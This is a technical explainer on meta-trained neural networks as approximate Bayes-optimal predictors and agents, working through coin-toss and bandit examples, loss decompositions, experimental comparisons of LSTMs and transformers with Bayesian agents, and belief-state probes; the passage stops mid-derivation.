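# Meta-trained sequence models as approximate Bayes-optimal agents

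## What are Bayes-optimal agents and meta-trained networks?

In Bayesian statistics and decision theory, a Bayes-optimal agent is a predictor or decision-maker that achieves the best possible average result over a given collection of tasks when it starts without any information about which task it faces. In machine learning, a meta-trained network is a neural network with memory that is trained on data from many different tasks and uses its memory to adapt to a new task while its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) stay fixed. A network can reach the best average score over many tasks only by behaving as the Bayes-optimal agent for those tasks would, so training for a good average score pushes it toward Bayesian behaviour, at least in principle.

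### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose a mint produces coins of every possible bias, and someone picks one at random and starts tossing it. The coin is the task, τ, and τ also denotes its probability of heads. A Bayesian predictor starts with a prior, w, which assigns a probability to each task before any data arrive. Here w is uniform, meaning every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Now the coin lands heads, heads, tails, heads. The likelihood is the probability that a coin of bias τ produces exactly that sequence, which is τ³(1 − τ). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total is 1. The result is the posterior, the updated distribution over coins, here with density 20τ³(1 − τ). It peaks at 3/4, the observed share of heads, but is broad enough to leave about a 19% chance that the coin favours tails.

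To predict the fifth toss, the predictor averages the forecasts of all the coins, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior prediction, and it gives heads a probability of 4/6. After h heads and k tails the general rule is

(h + 1) / (h + k + 2).

The answer is below 3/4 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one head and one tail seen in advance. A predictor that forms this weighted average at every step is a Bayesian mixture, ξ. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the mixture adapts. Its weights change with every toss, and with more data its predictions approach those of the true coin.

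The rule uses only h and k, so the order of the tosses makes no difference. A sufficient statistic is a summary of past observations that keeps everything needed for optimal prediction or action, and for this coin two counts are enough. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 possible sequences but only 21 possible pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues draw the ideal coin predictor as a small machine whose states are these pairs. Each toss moves it to a new state, and heads-then-tails leads to the same state as tails-then-heads. A network that predicts such coins optimally has to carry the same information in its memory, though it may encode it differently.

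### Log-loss, KL divergence and regret

The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. In base 2, log-loss is measured in bits, so an outcome with a predicted probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and an outcome with a predicted probability of 1/4 has a loss of two. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that a technique called arithmetic coding turns any sequential predictor into a file compressor. The length of the compressed file in bits equals the predictor's total log-loss up to a small constant, so better prediction means better compression, and vice versa.

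For the four tosses above, the mixture's account looks like this:

| Toss | Heads, tails so far | Predicted probability of heads | Outcome | Log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | heads | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2/3 | heads | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 3/4 | tails | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 3/5 | heads | 0.74 |

The mixture's total loss is 4.32 bits. If the coin's true bias is 3/4, a predictor fixed at 3/4 would have a loss of 3.25 bits. The difference of about 1.1 bits is the mixture's regret, which is its total extra loss relative to a stated reference predictor. On a sequence this short, the mixture also does worse than a predictor that treats every coin as fair, whose loss is exactly 4 bits. After 100 tosses with 75 heads, the mixture does better than the fair-coin predictor, with a loss of about 84.3 bits compared with 100. The predictor fixed at 3/4 has a loss of about 81.1 bits,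 so the mixture's regret has only tripled over a sequence 25 times as long.

KL divergence is the average version of the same comparison. It is the extra log-loss to expect from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. With μ for the true source and x for the possible outcomes,

D(μ ‖ ξ) = Σ μ(x) log₂ [μ(x) / ξ(x)].

If the true bias is 3/4 and the mixture predicts 4/6, the expected extra log loss on the next toss is about 0.024 bits. For the fair-coin predictor it is 0.19 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if the predictor assigns zero probability to an outcome the source can produce.

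Both measures depend on the choice of reference. For meta-trained networks, the reference can be the true source μ or the mixture ξ, which starts with no more information about the task than the network has. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) uses ξ, summing the KL divergence between the Bayes-optimal prediction and the network's prediction over a whole sequence. Early in a sequence, a network can be very close to ξ and still far from μ, because there have been too few flips to identify the coin.

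### From predicting to acting

Unlike a predictor of coin tosses, an agent that acts affects what it observes. The standard minimal example is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses a version with several arms, each of which pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. The agent doesn't know these probabilities at the start, and it tries to collect as much as it can in a fixed number of pulls.

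Suppose an agent knows that one arm pays out two times in three. It has never pulled a second arm, and its prior over that arm's payout rate is uniform. The second arm's predicted payout is only 1/2, so the agent should choose the first arm if it has a single pull left. But the second arm has a one in three chance of being better. With thousands of pulls left, trying it a few times would give up little expected payout, and finding that it is better would improve every later pull. The agent therefore has to balance exploring (pulling an arm for information) against exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best now).

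A Bayes-optimal agent resolves the conflict by picking the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, including any it can later earn from the information it gains now. For arms of this kind, the sufficient statistic is again a set of counts, the successes and failures of each arm. The Gittins index is a number computed separately for each arm. Always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal when the arms are independent, rewards are discounted, and the horizon is unlimited. Exact values are hard to compute, and Duan and colleagues used published approximations.

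*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) also defines regret for bandits, as the expected reward of the best arm minus the expected reward of the arm the agent pulled, summed over all pulls. A Bayes-optimal agent normally has some regret because it has to use some pulls to find the best arm.

"Optimal" here means having the best average performance over the task distribution (the probabilities with which tasks turn up), so an optimal agent can still do badly on a rare task. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimal agents as neutral to risk, because they consider only expected return, and neutral to ambiguity, because they act in unfamiliar situations as if they had the right probabilities. People are often averse to both risk and ambiguity.

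### The meta-training loop

Nothing so far involves a neural network. Memory-based meta-learning is a way to get one to do this kind of thing without programming Bayes' rule into it. For prediction, the loop that Ortega and colleagues set out runs as follows:

1. Draw a task τ from the task distribution w, and reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Generate a sequence from τ, one symbol at a time. Before each symbol the network, π, takes in the previous symbol, updates its memory and outputs probabilities for the next one. Add the log-loss of each prediction to a running total.
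3. After a batch of such sequences, change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Go back to the first step with fresh tasks, until the loss stops falling.

In the coin example, each pass draws a new bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and tosses a coin with that bias, say, ten times. The network never receives the bias as an input or a target, so it can lower its loss below one bit per toss only by using earlier tosses in a sequence to predict later ones. The task distribution thus serves as the prior, and whoever designs the training data chooses that prior, even if they don't realize it.

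For bandits and other decision problems, the network is trained to maximize reward instead of minimizing log-loss, and its input includes its own last action and the reward that followed. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. Duan and colleagues let the network play several episodes in each environment and cleared its memory only when a new environment began. Their objective was the total reward over all the episodes, so exploring a maze in the first episode could increase the reward in the second. This objective has no separate term for exploration, but the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the need to explore is implicit in maximizing reward across episodes.

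### Slow weights and fast memory

Meta-training slowly adjusts the network's weights over a very large number of sequences, so that they capture what the tasks have in common. Within a single sequence, the network also learns quickly what is particular to the current task and holds this in its memory. The weights are frozen after training, so only this faster learning continues.

The form of memory depends on the architecture. A recurrent network compresses the past into its hidden state, a list of numbers that it rewrites at every step. A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, instead keeps the earlier symbols in its context, up to a maximum length, and uses a mechanism called attention to draw on them directly for each new prediction.

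Exact Bayesian updating requires a sum over every possible task, which takes too much computation except in a few convenient cases like the coin. A meta-trained network avoids this sum by doing the heavy computation once, during training, and then producing each answer in a single forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output. This is called amortised inference. In-context learning is a broader term for observable adaptation to a task from the input sequence alone, with no change to the weights. Calling this adaptation amortised Bayesian inference adds the claim that it comes close to what Bayes' rule prescribes, and a network could adapt quite well in context without that being true.

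### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network could learn with frozen weights predates deep learning. Cotter and Conwell argued for it in 1990, and Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001), in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, showed that ordinary gradient training could produce such networks. Their simplest test used the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. Each sequence contained examples of one function, and at each step the network also received the correct answer to the previous example. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the LSTM (long short-term memory, which uses gated memory cells) succeeded fully. With its weights fixed, it took about ten examples to get a newly presented function right. They found that its memory cells represented the sixteen functions with a four-digit binary code. Training used the same sixteen functions, so the network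 was identifying which function from a familiar set had produced the examples, which is the kind of problem that Bayes' rule solves.

Younger and colleagues achieved meta-learning without changing the training algorithm. They changed only the training set, from many examples of one function to many examples of many functions.

Researchers returned to the approach in 2016 with larger networks. In *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) attached an external memory to a network so that it could make accurate predictions after only a few samples of new data. That November, Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, each extended the method to reinforcement learning, where the training signal is reward. Both groups described the result as one learning algorithm inside another, and both compared their networks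 on bandit problems with the Gittins index, a Bayesian benchmark.

In 2019, Ortega and colleagues, also at DeepMind, gave the general Bayesian account. They argued that the match with Bayesian agents follows from the training objective itself. For example, among training sequences that begin with three heads in four tosses, two in three continue with heads, so a network that fits those frequencies has learned the posterior prediction. The argument assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it.

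If those assumptions held well enough in practice, training would yield near-ideal Bayesian agents, on problems beyond coins and bandits too. This raises the question of whether we can use theorems about ideal Bayesian agents to reason about trained systems. Theorists have proved a good deal about ideal agents, including two that no computer can run. Solomonoff induction predicts with a prior over all computable sources, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, plans its actions with a prior of the same kind. The proofs apply to agents that do the Bayesian calculation exactly. A trained network can at best approximate it, and where the approximation is good depends only on its training data and architecture.

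## Why does training on many tasks favour Bayesian prediction?

Meta-training doesn't label sequences with the task that produced them, so the network can only fit the pooled data from all tasks. These data follow the Bayesian mixture ξ. The predictor with the lowest average log-loss is always the distribution that the data follow, so the best possible network predicts exactly as ξ does. Ortega and colleagues make this argument, which has a short proof.

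### Splitting the loss

Let x be a whole sequence, τ(x) the probability that task τ produces it, and π(x) the probability that the network gives it. The network predicts one symbol at a time, and π(x) is the product of those predictions, so its total log-loss on the sequence is −log₂ π(x). The expected loss weights each sequence by how often training produces it:

L(π) = Σ w(τ) τ(x) [−log₂ π(x)],

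where the sum runs over all tasks and all sequences of the training length.

The term in square brackets is the same for every task, because the network has only x to go on. We can therefore add up the tasks first. This gives the mixture, ξ(x) = Σ w(τ) τ(x), and the loss becomes

L(π) = Σ ξ(x) [−log₂ π(x)].

Training on many sources with hidden identities has the same expected loss as training on the single source ξ. If the network received the task's identity as an extra input, this equality would not hold, and the best network would predict with τ.

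Adding and subtracting log₂ ξ(x) inside the brackets splits the loss into two parts:

L(π) = Σ ξ(x) [−log₂ ξ(x)] + Σ ξ(x) log₂ [ξ(x) / π(x)] = H(ξ) + D(ξ ‖ π).

H(ξ) is the entropy of the mixture, the average number of bits that an ideal compressor needs for its sequences. It doesn't depend on the network, so training can change only D(ξ ‖ π), the KL divergence from ξ to the network.

It remains to show that a KL divergence is never negative. The natural logarithm of a positive number z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = π(x) / ξ(x), multiplying by ξ(x) and summing over every sequence that ξ can produce gives

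Σ ξ(x) ln [π(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ Σ π(x) − Σ ξ(x) ≤ 0.

The left side is −D(ξ ‖ π) times a positive constant, so the divergence is at least zero and equals zero only if π(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence x. This result, Gibbs' inequality, makes ξ the unique minimizer of the expected loss.

The split of expected loss into entropy and divergence holds for bad predictors as well as good ones, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states it in the same form. If a change to the weights lowers the expected loss by a tenth of a bit, it brings the network a tenth of a bit closer to ξ in KL divergence. This requires no assumption about the architecture or the training algorithm.

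### Where the posterior comes from

So far ξ is a distribution over whole sequences, whereas the network predicts one symbol at a time. Let y be the symbols so far and a the next symbol. For any distribution, the probability of a after y is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the shorter one, so

ξ(a | y) = ξ(ya) / ξ(y).

Writing the numerator as a sum over tasks turns this into

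ξ(a | y) = Σ w(τ | y) τ(a | y), with w(τ | y) = w(τ) τ(y) / ξ(y).

The formula for w(τ | y) is Bayes' rule, so the mixture's next prediction is the posterior prediction.

The divergence D(ξ ‖ π) can also be written as a sum over positions in the sequence. The term at each position is the average divergence between ξ's next prediction and the network's, with each history weighted by its probability under ξ. The sum is zero only if the network gives the posterior prediction after every history that can occur in training.

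### Two kinds of coin

Suppose that 80% of training sequences come from fair coins and 20% from biased coins that land heads nine times in ten. Among 10,000 such sequences, the expected numbers are:

| | Fair coins | Biased coins | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Begin with three heads | 1,000 | 1,458 | 2,458 |
| Continue with a fourth head | 500 | 1,312 | 1,812 |

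Of the 2,458 sequences that begin with three heads, 1,812 continue with another head, a proportion of 0.737. A network that fits the training data well will output 0.737 after three heads, and it can do so without representing Bayes' rule.

The Bayesian calculation gives the same answer. After three heads, the posterior probability of a biased coin is 1,458 / 2,458, or 0.593, up from a prior of 0.2. The predicted probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 0.407 × 0.5 + 0.593 × 0.9 = 0.737. If the fourth toss lands tails, the probability of a biased coin drops to 0.226 and the predicted probability of heads drops to 0.590.

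After three heads, a network might instead pick the more probable coin and output 0.9, as if that choice were certain. Its average loss on the fourth toss would be 0.985 bits, compared with 0.831 bits for the posterior prediction. That is barely better than the 1 bit of a network that always outputs 1/2. The 0.9 forecast does badly because 1,000 of the 2,458 sequences come from fair coins, and half of those continue with tails.

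If fair and biased coins each make up half of the training data, the prediction after three heads rises to 0.841. Only the training mix, which is the prior, has changed. This prior is how often each kind of coin appears in the dataset, and it doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule, because among sequences that share a given beginning, the tasks already appear in their posterior proportions.

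Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise without a designed mix of tasks, even from one long stream of data. If the network's memory has finitely many states, it must return to some state again and again. The stretches between returns then resemble separate training sequences that start from the same memory state but with the source in different conditions. The researchers warn that designers can't easily control what a network learns in this way.

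The choice of loss determines which Bayesian quantity the network learns. In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train networks on simulated datasets paired with the correct answers and derive the optimum for several losses. For a network that estimates a parameter under squared error, the optimal output is the posterior mean. For a network that chooses between models under log-loss on the correct label, it is the posterior probability of each model. After three heads in the 80/20 example, the network trained with squared error should estimate the probability of heads as 0.737, although no coin in the training data has that probability. The network trained with log-loss should give a probability of 0.593 that the coin is biased. For an agent trained on reward, the optimum is a Bayes-optimal policy.

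### What it costs not to know the task

A predictor that knew the task would use τ from the start. The mixture starts without that knowledge, but there is a limit to its extra loss. Since ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(τ) τ(x), the whole sum must be at least as large as that term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(τ) τ(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ τ(x) + log₂ [1 / w(τ)].

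Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* that the mixture's regret relative to a predictor that knew the task is at most log₂ [1 / w(τ)] bits, on every sequence and at any length.

In the 80/20 example, the limit on regret is 2.32 bits if the coin is biased and 0.32 bits if it is fair. On an unbroken run of heads, the regret relative to the biased coin is 1.57 bits after three tosses and 2.31 bits after ten. The limits average 0.72 bits when weighted by how common each kind of coin is.

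With a million equally likely tasks, the limit on the total extra loss is about 20 bits, the number needed to specify one item in a list of a million. Doubling the number of tasks adds one bit. Because the limit doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, the average extra loss per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The limit is higher for a rare task than for a common one, but it is still finite and covers the whole sequence.

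The bound requires the true task to have positive prior weight. If a mint produces coins of every possible bias, each bias has prior weight zero, so the regret has no fixed ceiling and grows by about half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles. The bound also applies only to ξ itself. Li and Teng show that a predictor that approximates ξ can do much worse on tasks with a small prior weight.

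### What a real network would need

To conclude that a trained network behaves like ξ, we need four further assumptions: realisability, successful optimisation, unlimited data, and test sequences within the support of the training distribution.

Realisability means that some setting of the weights makes the network predict exactly as ξ does. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues prove that this requires memory if the correct predictions for two of the tasks stay different as the sequence grows. ξ's predictions converge to the correct ones on each task, but a memoryless predictor makes the same forecasts whatever symbols came before, so it can't converge to two different values. In the 80/20 example, the best memoryless predictor gives heads a probability of 0.58 on every toss. It loses about 0.09 bits per toss relative to a predictor that is given the coin's bias, for as long as the sequence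 lasts. The result holds for networks of any size. It also extends to stationary models that use only a fixed number of recent symbols, though a longer window should allow a better approximation.

Even for a network with memory, realisability is a reasonable assumption for small problems but an idealisation for rich ones. To predict coin flips, the network only has to keep two counts. In the worst case, when no two histories can share a summary, Ortega and colleagues note that the number of cases the network has to distinguish grows exponentially with sequence length. If a network can't represent ξ, its optimum is the closest predictor it can represent. *Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference For Prediction* (2018) reached a similar conclusion for a supervised form of meta-learning, in which training finds the best approximation to the posterior prediction, measured by KL divergence averaged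 over tasks.

The argument also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", since success depends on the architecture, the optimizer, the shape of the loss surface and the tasks. Gradient descent on a neural network is not generally guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, so the assumption is always an idealisation, although it may be nearly true in easy cases.

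The expected loss L(π) is an average over unlimited data. A simulator that generates fresh sequences at every training step comes close to this, but a fixed dataset doesn't, because the predictor with the lowest loss on it reproduces the dataset's own frequencies, including chance deviations from the true ones. Li and Yang also caution that the ideal rule's optimality doesn't automatically carry over to a network trained on finitely many tasks.

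The last assumption, about the test data, can fail in two ways. Suppose the 80/20 network is tested on a coin that lands heads only one time in ten. No such coin occurs in training, but fair coins can produce any sequence, so ξ still has a definite prediction after every history. The posterior settles on the fair coin, so ξ and a perfectly trained network would both keep predicting heads with probability 1/2. Their average log loss would be about 0.53 bits per toss higher than if they predicted with the coin's true bias.

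The training loss has no term for a sequence that is longer than any in training or contains a new symbol, so a network can be exactly optimal in training and predict anything on such a sequence. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues attribute behaviour outside the training distribution to the architecture's built-in tendencies, which Bayesian theory doesn't describe.

Even inside the support, rare histories come close to this condition. In the 80/20 example, about one sequence in 1,280 begins with ten tails. If a network then predicted heads with probability 0.9, where ξ predicts almost exactly 1/2, its expected loss would rise by less than a thousandth of a bit, so training would do very little to correct the error.

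In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) list limited expressivity, limited data, poor optimisation and unfamiliar inputs as the main concerns about applying the Bayesian view to large models, but they still expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The decomposition supports this expectation if improvement means a lower expected loss on the training distribution, but it doesn't show how fast the gap will shrink or that it will ever close.

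### Mechanism and training dynamics

The loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, so two networks with identical outputs have identical losses even if they compute those outputs differently. For example, one might keep running counts of heads and tails while the other stores the whole sequence and recounts it at every step.

Ortega and colleagues trained a small network, an LSTM with 20 cells, on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the plot closely resembled the grid of counts that an ideal predictor would use. They point out that the training objective doesn't require this resemblance. A network may use more memory states than necessary, and training runs that start from different random weights can produce different internal mechanisms.

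The proof also identifies only the lowest point of the loss. It doesn't predict how long training will take to get near that point, which tasks the network will learn first, or whether it will use a different strategy along the way. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge in their review that the theory makes no predictions about training dynamics.

### Is the result a tautology?

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) contains a version of this result in which the tasks are random programs. The network "tautologically" converges to the distribution of the training data if it can represent that distribution and the learning algorithm can find the representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these two assumptions "unrealistic".

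The derivation largely assumes its conclusion and provides no evidence about neural networks. Predicting with the data's own distribution gives the lowest log-loss, so assuming that a network reaches the lowest log-loss means assuming that it matches that distribution. The posterior then follows by simple algebra, from dividing one sum by another.

The algebra is still useful because it rules out a fixed average, such as 0.58 for every toss, as the best fit to pooled data, and because it justifies amortised inference.

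ξ doesn't determine the tasks. Consider an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". At each step someone draws a ball at random, records its label, and puts it back along with another ball of the same kind. The urn has no hidden bias, but it produces every sequence with the same probability as the mint that makes coins of every bias, so the optimal prediction is again (h + 1) / (h + k + 2). A network trained on either source has the same target, so we can't tell from its predictions whether it is inferring a bias or keeping track of balls.

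When we call a network Bayesian because of its predictions, we mean only that they match the posterior average for some stated set of tasks. The experimenter chose the tasks for the simulated coins, but nobody chose them for text from the internet, and Genewein and colleagues concede in their review that it is hard even to define a task there.

Whether a particular training run has brought a network close to ξ is an empirical question. Where the tasks are simple enough for exact calculation, researchers can test this by subtracting H(ξ) from the network's average loss on fresh sequences. The difference estimates D(ξ ‖ π).

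## Do trained networks compute what a Bayesian agent computes?

On small problems with known answers, trained networks produce almost exactly the same outputs as a Bayesian agent. It is harder to establish whether they compute those outputs in the same way. In 2020, Mikulik and colleagues investigated both questions in recurrent networks, and later researchers have looked for representations of Bayesian beliefs inside transformers.

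### Fourteen tasks with exact solutions

Ten of the fourteen tasks involved prediction. Three used a coin of unknown bias, each with a different prior over biases, and three used a three-sided die. Two used waiting times with an unknown average, and two used measurements of an unknown quantity with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The other four were two-armed bandits. In two, each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, and in the other two the rewards were Gaussian. Every episode lasted 20 steps and began with a fresh draw from the prior.

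The networks had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers. Each layer had 32 units in the prediction tasks and 256 in the bandit tasks. An LSTM keeps two numbers per unit, so the memory held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. The researchers trained ten networks on each task, each starting from different random weights.

For prediction tasks, the researchers fed the same 500 sequences to the network and to the exact mixture ξ, then summed the KL divergence between the two predictions over all 20 steps. This comparison doesn't work for bandits, which can have several optimal policies with different action probabilities. For bandits, they used the absolute difference in reward between the network and an agent that follows the Gittins index.

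The median results over the ten runs were:

| Tasks | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, three priors | summed KL divergence | 3.2 to 6.1 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| Three-sided die, three priors | summed KL divergence | 3.8 to 9.2 | 0.005 to 0.007 |
| Gaussian measurements, two versions | summed KL divergence | 9.8 and 25.3 | 0.014 and 0.030 |
| Waiting times, two priors | summed KL divergence | 155 and 241 | 0.066 and 0.005 |
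| Bandits paying 1 or 0, two priors | reward difference | 0.109 and 0.151 | 0.005 and 0.004 |
| Gaussian bandits, two priors | reward difference | 0.415 and 0.083 | 0.010 and 0.002 |

The divergences appear to be in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For the coin with a uniform prior, the trained network diverged from the Bayesian mixture by 0.006 nats over the whole episode. The mixture loses about 1.15 nats on average over 20 tosses, relative to a predictor that knows the bias. The loss from imperfect training was therefore about half a percent of the loss from not knowing the bias.

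The bandit values appear to be averages per pull, because random play on the first bandit would lose about two units of reward over a full episode. If so, training closed at least 95% of the gap between the untrained networks and the benchmark.

The bandit evidence is weaker than the prediction evidence. Two agents can behave differently and earn the same reward, and the absolute difference between their rewards doesn't show which earned more. The Gittins rule is also optimal only for an unlimited horizon, but these episodes stop after 20 pulls, so the benchmark may be slightly suboptimal.

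Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks that had no recurrent memory and received only a window of the most recent steps. Short windows hurt performance badly. On some tasks, networks with a window as long as the episode performed nearly as well as the LSTM, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

### Convergence of separate training runs

To check whether the ten training runs on a task led to the same behaviour, Mikulik and colleagues measured, at regular points in training, how much each network's behaviour differed from that of the other networks and the Bayes-optimal agent. They then plotted all the agents in two dimensions, placing agents that behaved similarly close together. The runs were scattered early in training but later converged in much the same way on the Bayes-optimal agent. The networks learned some parts of an episode before others.

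Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-optimal agent is a fixed point of training, meaning that once training reaches it, training stays there. The runs support this for these tasks, though all ten used one architecture, chosen after preliminary trials. In those trials, layers of three units were in principle wide enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks tended to train more slowly and less reliably. A network that can represent the ideal predictor may therefore still be hard to train to match it.

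### Comparing memories by simulation

According to the theory of Ortega and colleagues, the network's memory should also track the sufficient statistics of the task. To test this, Mikulik and colleagues borrowed simulation from theoretical computer science. They treated the trained network and the Bayesian agent as state machines, which at each step combine their current state with a new input to produce an output and a new state.

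Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. An ideal coin predictor that keeps only the counts of heads and tails can simulate one that keeps the full list of tosses, because if we replace every list with its counts, each step and each prediction still agrees. The list machine can't simulate the counting machine, because "two heads, one tail" would have to correspond to a single list, and three different lists lead to those counts. The two predictors are therefore not computationally equivalent.

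An LSTM's memory consists of continuous numbers, so the researchers could only test for approximate simulation. They gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small separate network to translate one agent's states into the other's. They then measured two errors on 500 new episodes. The state error is the mean squared distance between the translated state and the other agent's actual state. The output error is the difference between the original agent's output and the output the other agent produces from the translated state.

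The first step was to reduce the LSTM's memory to its main directions of variation, keeping one direction for each number in the sufficient statistic (two to four). After training, these directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the memory's variance.

These are the median output errors for seven of the tasks after training:

| Task | LSTM states translated into the Bayesian agent | Bayesian states translated into the LSTM |
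|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, prior favouring tails | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian measurements, less noise | 0.013 | 0.746 |
| Waiting times, broader prior | 0.842 | 0.412 |
| Bandit paying 1 or 0, uniform prior | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian bandit, broader prior | 0.011 | 0.430 |

The Bayesian agent simulated the LSTM well on every task except one of the waiting-time tasks, but the LSTM was much worse at simulating the Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the LSTM's memory, like the list machine's, keeps distinctions that the task doesn't require. For example, the LSTM may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

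Some of the error may also come from the method. To put a Bayesian state into the LSTM, the researchers set the two to four main directions and left the others at their average values, which discarded any information the LSTM kept in those others.

On three of the four bandits, a trained LSTM with an implanted Bayesian state played about as badly as an untrained one. On the bandit with a uniform prior, for example, it differed from the benchmark by 0.104 per pull, compared with 0.109 for an untrained network. The error on the fourth bandit was only 0.008, but this is weaker evidence because the prior there already favours one arm.

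### What an untrained network already stores

Mikulik and colleagues ran the same tests on untrained networks as a control. For the coin with a uniform prior, training reduced the state error from 0.343 to 0.031 when the LSTM was translated into the Bayesian agent. On the bandits, trained and untrained networks often did not differ significantly. The median error fell with training from 0.036 to 0.023 on one bandit and rose from 0.028 to 0.040 on another.

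The researchers suspect a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights probably maps each input history to a different memory state, so it stores the whole history without any training. A flexible translation can then recover the counts from that state. A low state error therefore shows that the network contains the information, but an untrained network may contain it too.

The output error does distinguish trained from untrained networks. On the bandit with a uniform prior, it was 0.114 before training and 0.002 after. But these values are close to the differences in reward, 0.109 and 0.005. Once the translation has recovered the counts, the Bayesian agent plays well from them whether or not the network was trained, so the output error mostly measures how well the network itself plays. A random recurrent network with a well-trained output layer would probably pass this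 test too.

Implanting Bayesian states in the LSTM is a harder test, because it changes the network's memory and checks what the network does next. The match was poorest in this test. The experiments therefore strongly support near-identical behaviour but give much less support for a shared internal computation.

### Belief states in transformers

A transformer has a separate residual stream at each input position instead of one memory state carried from step to step. Each stream is a list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for Bayesian beliefs in these streams.

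Each transformer was trained on data from a single hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random over time, and it emits symbols with probabilities that depend on that state. The predictor is uncertain about the current hidden state, which plays the role of the task τ except that it can change at every step. A belief state is the posterior distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far.

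One of the sources, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). In the experiments, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The source then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

An ideal predictor starts with a belief of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After one A, its belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, the predictor first allows for a change of state, which gives (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). It then multiplies these numbers by the probability of a B in each state and rescales them to get (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). After B and then A, the first two numbers would be swapped, so the order of the symbols matters, unlike the order of coin tosses.

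Each belief is three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A network is unlikely to reproduce such a pattern by accident.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it received at most ten symbols. Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream for every possible input and used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the 64 numbers. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. This rules out the possibility that the regression could have produced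 the fractal from any set of activations.

The other source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and then starts again. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether it is the first random bit or the second, but the correct predictions for later symbols differ between the two cases. The source has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol.

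Here the final layer alone didn't contain the beliefs, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), but matched the differences between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The comparison somewhat favours beliefs because Shai and colleagues fitted the map to them. Even so, the result is good evidence that the transformer keeps information it doesn't need for the next prediction.

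### Decoding a belief and using it

Researchers call a regression of this kind a probe. A probe can show that the activations contain enough information to reconstruct a belief, but the network may not use that information. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, makes a related distinction by splitting a predictor's excess log-loss into two parts. If R is the internal representation and y the next symbol, the split is

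excess loss = [H(y | R) − H(y | past)] + E D(p(y | R) ‖ π(y | R)).

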